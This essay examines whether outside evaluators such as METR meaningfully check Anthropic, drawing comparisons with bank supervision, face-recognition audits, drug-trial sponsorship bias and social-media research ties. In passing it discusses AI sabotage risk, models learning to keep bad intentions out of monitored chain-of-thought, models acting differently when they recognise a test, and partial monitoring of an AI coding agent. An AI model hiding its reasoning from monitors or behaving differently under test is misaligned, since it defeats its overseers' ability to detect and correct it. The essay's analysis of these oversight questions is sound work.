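On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee that oversees business and technology asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, describing the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

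The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee that would read it in confidence. This answers Anthropic's reason well, since a confidential copy would help other developers only if somebody leaked it. However, every additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Even METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

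Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. Congress could then see the evidence without relying on the company's goodwill.

METR has an advantage over a bank supervisor in that it publishes its findings. Bank supervisors in the United States generally keep examination results confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. They can act on what they find without persuading the public, whereas METR has to persuade the public or the company because it cannot give orders.

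### A critic's case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The essay responded to Amodei's proposal and appeared in mid-September, a month before the announcement about the six employees.

Gyges considers METR's closeness to AI company employees the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to these employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The law requires accountants to be independent of their clients. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and so would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges believes METR would probably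 have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic by that standard.

Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are the main product those companies sell and may be worth millions of dollars. The essay traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, had paid for that programme, and Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

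METR lists many donors and says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could probably survive the loss of a $10 million grant. It would have more trouble replacing the access and free tokens it gets from AI companies, because only those companies can provide access to their unreleased models.

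Gyges compares METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluating models. That may be too pessimistic, since METR's website lists 25 people as technical staff. The comparison is fair if METR's task is to watch everything Anthropic does, but it matters less if METR investigates one question at a time. Two and a half people were enough to estimate the pace of Anthropic's progress. But Amodei's proposal includes verification, and six people could not verify that thousands of employees were following every safety rule.

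Gyges treats the lack of legal authority as the least of the objections, though it may be the most important. Even if METR hired more staff, found new donors and moved to another building, Anthropic could still end its access. Gyges writes that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an established auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

The essay contrasts Amodei's plan with real regulation and argues that societies let industries regulate themselves mostly in entertainment, where government rules would raise free speech questions. One exception outside entertainment is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. But FINRA works under a federal agency, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. This supports Gyges's main point that companies can opt out of oversight unless it has a legal basis.

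Gyges is less convincing when accusing Amodei of making the banking comparison to undermine regulation. The main evidence is that the comparison fits badly. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for placing outsiders among a company's staff. He does not say that METR would have a regulator's powers, although readers could easily get that impression.

The November assessment also provides some evidence that METR is not too friendly with Anthropic to contradict it. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but questioned whether Anthropic had been right about its own warning threshold. An evaluator unwilling to contradict Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the point. Still, one public disagreement cannot show what METR chose not to pursue, and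 METR's own account of the pilot is a reason to keep asking about that.

### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Nine days after Gyges, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who doubted that the field was ready for "auditing", wrote an essay offering a different way to make evaluators trustworthy. They would publish enough of their evidence that readers do not have to rely on their judgement.

Companies' claims about safety are still too vague to audit, so Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists. They would form their own hypotheses about risk, look for evidence in whatever way seems promising, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could interpret the evidence for themselves.

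Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them, which is hard to do privately because of social and legal barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. It is hard to tell careful work from a favour to the company when an investigator publishes only a verdict, so publishing methods and evidence would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring someone friendly.

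Cotra accepts that limited staff time and redactions will always leave gaps. Even METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as its authors could.

Nobody could claim the same for the November assessment, which METR published six weeks later. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another through public evidence, but Anthropic made its redactions to stop other companies from learning things that might speed them up. This conflict goes beyond one company's caution. For some topics, the two aims are compatible. A company could describe how it monitors its agents without revealing much about how to build better ones. But an explanation of why research at Anthropic is going twice as fast would also,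 to some extent, help other companies speed up their own.

Full publication may be unwise for such questions, but another qualified group, such as a second evaluator or a parliamentary committee, could read the unredacted assessment in private and report whether the conclusions followed from it. This would keep much of Cotra's third benefit, the ability to judge the evaluators, without giving the details to competitors. If Anthropic agrees to Byrne's request for a confidential copy, that would be a first attempt at such a check.

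### Government evaluators inside companies

In the week that Anthropic refused the committee's request, Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI safety laws. White told the committee that they included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). A law could also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would be closer to the banking model.

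Under such a law, the government would choose the evaluators, and a company could not dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. A regulator with the right powers could also act on their findings, which METR cannot do. Companies would have fewer chances to reward a friendly evaluator with more access, although government staff can also grow close to the people they supervise.

A law would not by itself supply people who know what to look for. The government would have to compete for them with the companies they would supervise, or borrow them from organisations like METR. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

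## Do developers act on what researchers tell them?

METR can tell Anthropic what it thinks is wrong, but it cannot make the company fix anything. Judging whether persuasion works requires a fairly strict definition of "acting on advice", because people use the phrase to mean four different things.

| Response | What the developer does | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a document | Rewrites a claim and leaves the product as it was | The text before and after, with the researchers' original comment |
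| Changes the system | Alters the code, model or safeguards in use | The same test before and after, run by outsiders, and proof that the new version is live |
| Changes a policy | Adopts different rules for staff or future products | The old and new rules with their dates, and records of staff following them |
| Acknowledges the advice | Agrees, thanks the researchers or promises to look into it | A public statement or letter |

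None of this evidence shows why the developer made the change, which it may have planned anyway. Crediting the researchers would require evidence that links the change to their finding, such as an engineer's note on the repair or a comparison with similar companies that nobody had examined.

A company can also improve its account of a safeguard that isn't working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's document of the same name.

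### The first two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's reviews of these reports are the fullest public record of a developer answering outside criticism. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that a model might, on its own initiative, do something that helps cause a later catastrophe.

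METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October, after both sides had revised their texts several times. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it casts real doubt on a claim without threatening the main conclusion. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

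One exchange between METR and Anthropic concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's staff monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what the text contains, the model may learn to keep such intentions out of it. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic replied that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

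Few cases of influence are documented this well, because METR describes each step from its question to the revision. But the revision changed only a document. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on the reasoning in future, and found it "promising" that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction, though this response was only an acknowledgement and a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, still lists exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure among its topics. The promised steps may have come too late for the models concerned.

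The next review covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR got Anthropic's draft on 11 February 2026, sent back a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then published reviews of both versions, whereas readers of the 2025 review had seen only the end of the process. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February draft, which shows the reviewers' opinion of the report as they first received it.

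In the later version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers dropped two significant and six minor issues because of Anthropic's revisions. In one of the significant issues, the reviewers had asked Anthropic to state more clearly what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in a form that a test could disprove.

Other objections became less serious without any revision. METR had worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, a problem Anthropic had scanned for. It downgraded this issue from significant to minor after Anthropic privately supplied more results and explained that staff had checked by hand the 4% of tasks on which the scan had failed. The number of issues can therefore fall because the developer persuaded the reviewers, rather than because it acted on their criticism.

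Several recommendations in the March review would have required changes to systems. METR wanted Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. It also wanted an investigation of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Readers can check whether Anthropic followed the monitoring advice by looking for the percentage in later reports, but they would need published experiments to check the investigation.

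### A conclusion that METR accepted and an argument that it didn't

METR's May 2026 review was harsher. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific work. Most of the company's tests for this ability were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion.

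The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Staff could also see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold.

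Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Three thought a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought a personal message could push people towards a reassuring answer, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

METR again wrote two reviews. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated one, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

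| Criticism | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted an employee who never directly answered the crucial question as a "no" | Significant issue | Removed |
| Anthropic left out that the survey asked only about "modest" software improvements | Minor issue | Removed |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant issue | Unchanged |
| Staff may be poor judges of how much AI affects their work | Significant issue | Unchanged |
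| AI could speed up research dramatically before it can automate all of it | Significant issue | Unchanged |
| Overall judgement | Risk very low, but the evidence presented is inadequate | Unchanged |

The two expected corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but don't make the survey any stronger. The updated review doesn't prove that Anthropic made the corrections. METR said it would publish another version only if Anthropic's final text differed in a way that affected METR's opinions, so a reader has to check the final text.

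METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own test results, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a whole field. Without that outside evidence, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical. Anthropic therefore kept its conclusion even though METR had successfully challenged much of the evidence for it, so the review probably added little pressure to conduct a better survey.

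In March, METR advised Anthropic to find something more rigorous than a survey of 16 people. The criticism in May was of Anthropic's February report, which came before this advice, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the advice. The August report is a fairer test. In it, Anthropic discussed indicators of how fast its research was speeding up, and METR had recommended in May that it track more of these. But Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration when it wrote the February report, so it may just have been continuing its own work.

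### Changes of policy

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its safety policy since February, including an updated threshold for automated research and new arrangements for reviewing and redacting risk reports. In May, METR had complained that Anthropic considered only full automation. The policy in force from July also has a test for whether AI is doubling the pace of progress, which would address that complaint. However, Mowshowitz describes the new thresholds as more detailed versions of simpler statements, so the policy may already have included the idea.

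A new policy can also be weaker than the old one. Mowshowitz points out that the updated threshold for biological weapons covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes. Mowshowitz also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing.

METR's best claim to influence concerns the terms of the reviews. In March and May it wrote that it wanted to move away from Anthropic's general right to veto publication, and that right was gone by the November assessment. METR had to agree to the new terms, so its wishes probably had some influence, though Anthropic's chief executive had also promised evaluators more access by then.

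### Did METR's review lead Anthropic to declare its threshold met?

For the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's policy to apply, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. METR published a judgement about this threshold in November, and Anthropic announced its own five days later.

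| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Last day covered by Anthropic's August risk report |
| August | Anthropic publicly reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | In an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that the July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its newest released model, taken alone, does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
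| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |

METR's criticism was partly about wording. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic had written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

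Anthropic may have acted without pressure from METR, although the sequence of dates suggests otherwise. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might imminently meet the threshold. Its own estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz cites an acceleration of at least 1.5 from one model's documentation about six weeks earlier, and of about 1.7 from another's. METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data and could have reached similar views separately.

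METR and Anthropic were also answering different questions. METR asked whether the July models had already crossed the line, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic explained that its statement reflected its expectations for later models and its "overall rate of progress", not evidence from the models it already had. A company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to keep its prospectus accurate, whatever an evaluator publishes.

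METR may still have influenced the decision. Its staff had been questioning Anthropic's staff since August, and the company saw the text in advance to redact it, so METR could have changed minds well before 5 November. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this doesn't show whether METR persuaded him or merely agreed with him. Drafts of the prospectus or minutes of the decision might show whether METR had an effect.

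The statement of 10 November also does not yet amount to a change to a system. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. In its policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

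### Twelve months inside AstraZeneca

In *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022), of the University of Oxford, observed the drug company AstraZeneca's internal activities for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its use of AI. An ethics-based audit compares an organisation's conduct with moral principles, in this case ones that AstraZeneca had adopted for itself. The researchers studied how an audit works within a large organisation and did not set out to measure error rates in the company's models.

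The changes the researchers could see were mostly in policy. In a companion paper written with AstraZeneca staff, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2022), Mökander, Sheth and colleagues describe new compliance documents, a practical guide for employees, an internal advice service and a board to resolve difficult cases. The company had committed to its principles before the study began, so these measures are not evidence that the researchers' presence changed anything.

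The remaining difficulties were common to managing any large company. Different parts of AstraZeneca worked in different ways, which made common standards hard to apply. Staff had to agree on which systems fell within the audit and explain the new rules to colleagues. Mökander and Floridi also describe measuring actual outcomes as an unsolved problem. In their year of access, they saw clearly how the company organised its response, but not whether patients or employees were better off.

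### Public criticism and a second test

The best evidence that developers changed a system in response to research comes from researchers who had no special access. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed whether a photographed face was a man's or a woman's. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In *Gender Shades* (2018) they named the companies and showed that the products made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

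*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by then. The second audit also covered two competitors, Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 0% |
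| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 0.26% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | 0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0% |

These numbers are unusually strong evidence that the companies fixed their products. Outsiders tested software that customers could buy, using the same pictures both times, and every company they had named did much better the second time. The results are too old to show how products on sale today perform.

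The evidence that the audit prompted the repairs is good but incomplete. Amazon and Kairos, which had escaped criticism, performed worse than the companies that had been criticized, as one would expect if public embarrassment had driven the repairs. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The criticized companies also knew what sort of pictures the first test had used and could have concentrated on those.

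Independent re-testing mattered in IBM's case because the company's own figure alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. After the first audit, IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, using its own set of photographs similar to the audit's. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, though differences in the photographs and settings may account for some of the gap.

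Pressure from outside may have effects that are easier to measure than those of advice from inside, without being more effective. Face analysis products had a public interface and a simple right answer for each picture, so anyone with the photographs could repeat the test. No outsider can do that with Anthropic's internal monitoring, so METR may have prompted equally impressive repairs there that outsiders can't measure.

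### Who inside the company hears the advice

Engineers are usually the people who can tell researchers what a system does. At Anthropic, it took staff with technical knowledge to discover that the first answer about training pressure was wrong. But fixing a fault can require someone else, with the authority to fund monitoring of ten times as much activity or to decide that a survey of 16 colleagues is no longer enough to support a safety claim.

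The AstraZeneca study supports this, since the obstacles Mökander and Floridi found had more to do with coordination and authority than with technique. Meta's executives often declined to use their own staff's ideas for reducing polarising content, so more conversations with engineers, who already knew about the problem, would not have helped.

Researchers may therefore get further by reaching whoever can approve a change, or whoever can put pressure on that person. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to hold the company to its public mission, is authorised to request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report and urges it to do so next time. The advice to reach such people rests on a few examples and common sense, because none of these cases involved a comparison between audits that reached managers and audits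 that reached only engineers.

### When the audit reports a pass

pymetrics passed its audit, so nobody learned how it would have used the 30 days that its contract allowed for repairs. The auditors did urge it to publish its validation studies, but a company that has just passed can ignore a suggestion like that at little cost.

METR's reviews are more revealing because they contain real criticism, and Anthropic rewrote claims in response. But METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, and it rated no issue critical in its reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Anthropic could accept all of these verdicts without withdrawing a model or delaying a launch.

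## Do payment, access and long relationships bias the researchers?

METR may have been right to agree with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. But an evaluator that relied on free computing from a company and hoped for more access the next year might have reached the same conclusion for worse reasons, and readers can't tell from the verdict alone which of these happened.

A conflict of interest is a payment, relationship or hope of future benefit that could sway a researcher's judgement. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* states that a conflict "does not imply wrongdoing on anyone's part", and that the university must eliminate some conflicts but can often manage others.

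### Routes of influence

| Route | How it could sway judgement | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Researchers soften a finding to secure this fee or the next one | A contract that fixes the fee whatever the result. Disclosure warns readers but leaves the incentive in place |
| Free computing | Researchers come to depend on something they could not afford to buy | Disclosure of the amount, or a contract that guarantees the supply for a set period |
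| Hope of renewed access | Researchers avoid annoying the company | A contract with a minimum term, or a legal right of access. Recusal is no help if everyone on the team needs the access |
| Joint authorship | Company staff influence the emphasis, and researchers avoid embarrassing colleagues | A separate report by the outsiders alone, and recusal from judging a co-author's other work |
| Past or future employment | Researchers feel loyal to an old employer, hold its shares or want a job there | Disclosure and recusal for past jobs and shares; a waiting period before taking a new job |
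| Friendship | Researchers trust a friend's explanation too easily or dislike contradicting it | Mainly recusal |

Direct payment is the easiest of these to regulate, though evaluators disagree about how. Under the policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges companies a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Both policies deal well with the fee for a single project, but Apollo may still want another contract and METR still needs more access.

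Researchers can easily overlook free computing because no money changes hands. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) asks researchers to disclose it along with funding, jobs, shares and relatives at a company, whether or not they think it affected their work. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) follows the checklist closely, disclosing even that a Swiss public grant covered about $70 of model use. Small benefits can matter in other fields. Ferdinand (2026), in *Drug company gifts, meals, and payments to doctors lead to worse prescribing*, reports on a review of 93 studies which found that doctors who accept such benefits prescribe less appropriately and at higher cost. Prescribing differs from research, so this finding is only a reason for caution.

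Contracts tend to restrict a researcher's next job to protect the company rather than readers. Christo Wilson promised pymetrics not to work for its competitors. A clause to protect readers would have stopped an auditor from joining the audited company for a year or two.

Research institutions already treat friendship as a conflict of interest. The University of Waterloo's *Conflict of interest guidelines for applications undergoing merit or ethical review* give the example of a board member reviewing a close friend's application. *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, from the British public research funder UKRI, also covers close regular collaboration. Recusal works in these cases because another reviewer can usually step in. Recusal would be harder at METR, where some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, because many of the people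 qualified to replace them probably have friends at the same companies.

### When the audited company chooses the auditor

An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence that dependence on a client can change what auditors report. Plants there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

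For those plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians from another agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors were 80% less likely to do this under the new system. Those who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

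Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. These rules had not prevented the false reports, which suggests that limiting how long a firm can audit a plant achieves little if the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. The market was also unusually bad. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. Nothing in the record of pymetrics, Meta or Anthropic suggests anything as crude as skipping the measurements. But an AI evaluator who leaned towards the company would be harder to catch. A second technician could expose a false reading by measuring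 the same chimney two weeks later, while nobody can check a judgement such as "the risk is very low" that way.

### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the most evidence on whether published results differ with sponsorship. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can look for the effects of industry funding much as they would look for the effects of a drug. They can do this because most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare.

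Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. It expresses the differences as risk ratios:

risk ratio = share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome ÷ share of other studies with that outcome

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
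|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The evidence on harms is too limited to support any conclusion. The last ratio is perhaps the most relevant to audits, because it suggests that sponsored researchers more often wrote conclusions that their own results did not support.

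The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method, such as whether researchers assigned patients properly or reported all the outcomes they had planned. They did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). Cochrane concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable results through biases that the standard checks miss. A company might, for example, test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise excellent trial. But companies might also mainly sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, and a comparison of published studies can't easily rule that out.

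*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in more recent trials. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

Academic co-authors do not necessarily give a trial much independence. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. They found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. Meta did not pay the academics on its election project for that work, but they too relied on tables that its employees had prepared.

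### Ties in social media research

The medical method can't be applied directly to social media research, because researchers often leave their links to companies out of their papers. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for these links in other sources. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They used a public index of research papers and the companies' grant announcements to find out whether each author had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, been employed there, or worked jointly with the companies' staff. They then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

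They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a link recent enough to fall under the journal's competing-interest rules, which go back three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
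| A tie in public data | 49% |

Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The mix of funding, collaboration and employment was similar whether or not a paper disclosed its ties, so an honest belief among authors that a grant counts but an old joint paper doesn't explains little of the nondisclosure. The researchers also found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time.

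The 49% is easy to misread because it counts a whole paper if even one author had a tie. Only 21% of authors did. If every author had a 21% chance of a tie, about half of all three-author papers would have at least one author with a tie. The definition is also broad. A Microsoft grant counts in a study of Twitter, because research on a competitor, or on social media in general, could affect Microsoft's business. That rule is sensible for disclosure, but it covers many links that are unlikely to have affected the work.

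Ties to companies are concentrated in a small group of authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had funding from or worked with each company, and found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. This measure counts years, so a small grant counts as much as a large one. Some of the concentration arises because most authors had no ties at all. But authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, so few prominent researchers could comment on the field as complete outsiders.

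Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the others, both in academic citations and in news coverage, social media and policy documents. Companies may have promoted them, but tied researchers may also have had better data or already been better known.

### Editors, reviewers and topics

Journals rely on editors and reviewers to catch an author's bias, but some of them also have ties to the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a tie to one of the four companies. The figure for authors was 21%, but for editors the researchers also searched CVs, which probably explains part of the difference. The CVs showed that the search of public data had picked up only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

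Tied editors handled 35% of the papers, and none of the published papers disclosed this. About 11% of the papers these editors handled, or only about six papers, were by their own recent co-authors. The researchers found no independent editor who had handled a recent co-author's paper.

Most reviewers are anonymous. Of the 82 who had agreed to be named, about 30% had a recent tie, though they may have told the editor in private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate and that each paper had two of them, and estimated that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They describe the rest as "independent of industry influence", which wrongly implies that industry influenced all of the 80%, since a reviewer who once had a Google grant may have been the paper's harshest critic.

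The researchers divided the papers into five groups according to which earlier work they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. In the other three groups, on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, ties were about as common as in the whole set. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer studies of users' mistakes to studies of their own design decisions. The pattern is consistent with that preference influencing research, but doesn't prove that it did.

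### How funding can change a field without changing anyone's mind

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), describes how company funding can bias the published evidence without any dishonesty, through a mechanism called industrial selection. Suppose that ten researchers study whether a platform harms its users. Five prefer short experiments, which tend to find no effect, and five prefer studies over several years, which tend to find one. If the company funds only the first five, they can publish more, win promotions and train more students. The published evidence then shifts towards "no effect", even though all ten researchers reported exactly what they found.

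Disclosure does little about this, because each funded paper may be sound. Contract terms that protect a researcher's right to publish don't help either. Funding the other five from another source would help.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that researchers can apply stricter statistical standards to harms than to benefits. Meta's own staff accepted a threshold of p < 0.1 when measuring how Facebook improved well-being. In the 2020 election project, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would still have met Meta's looser threshold.

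The inconsistency is only weak evidence that the academics were biased. They tested many outcomes, so correcting for multiple tests was good practice. Meta's use of a looser threshold in its own research is more questionable.

### What the ties do not establish

Unlike the medical researchers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the findings of papers with and without industry ties, so they can't say whether those ties altered any result. They also can't tell whether companies seek out researchers who are already prominent or whether company support helps make researchers prominent. The study covers a few leading journals and misses links that leave no public trace, such as unrestricted gifts, consulting and shares, so the researchers regard their figures as a minimum.

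Other people can't easily check the figures, because the researchers withheld their data and the core of their code to avoid identifying individuals. They disclosed their own links to technology companies in detail. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that two of them attended, and those two belong to a university centre that had received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

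A similar dispute was already under way before this study appeared. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics on Meta's election project, rejected an article's claim that recent research had given companies "control over the coding of variables", though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers make their findings hard to replicate. Both sides are partly right, since the project's academics approved the code that Meta's staff wrote but could not rebuild Meta's classifiers.

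### The comparison with tobacco

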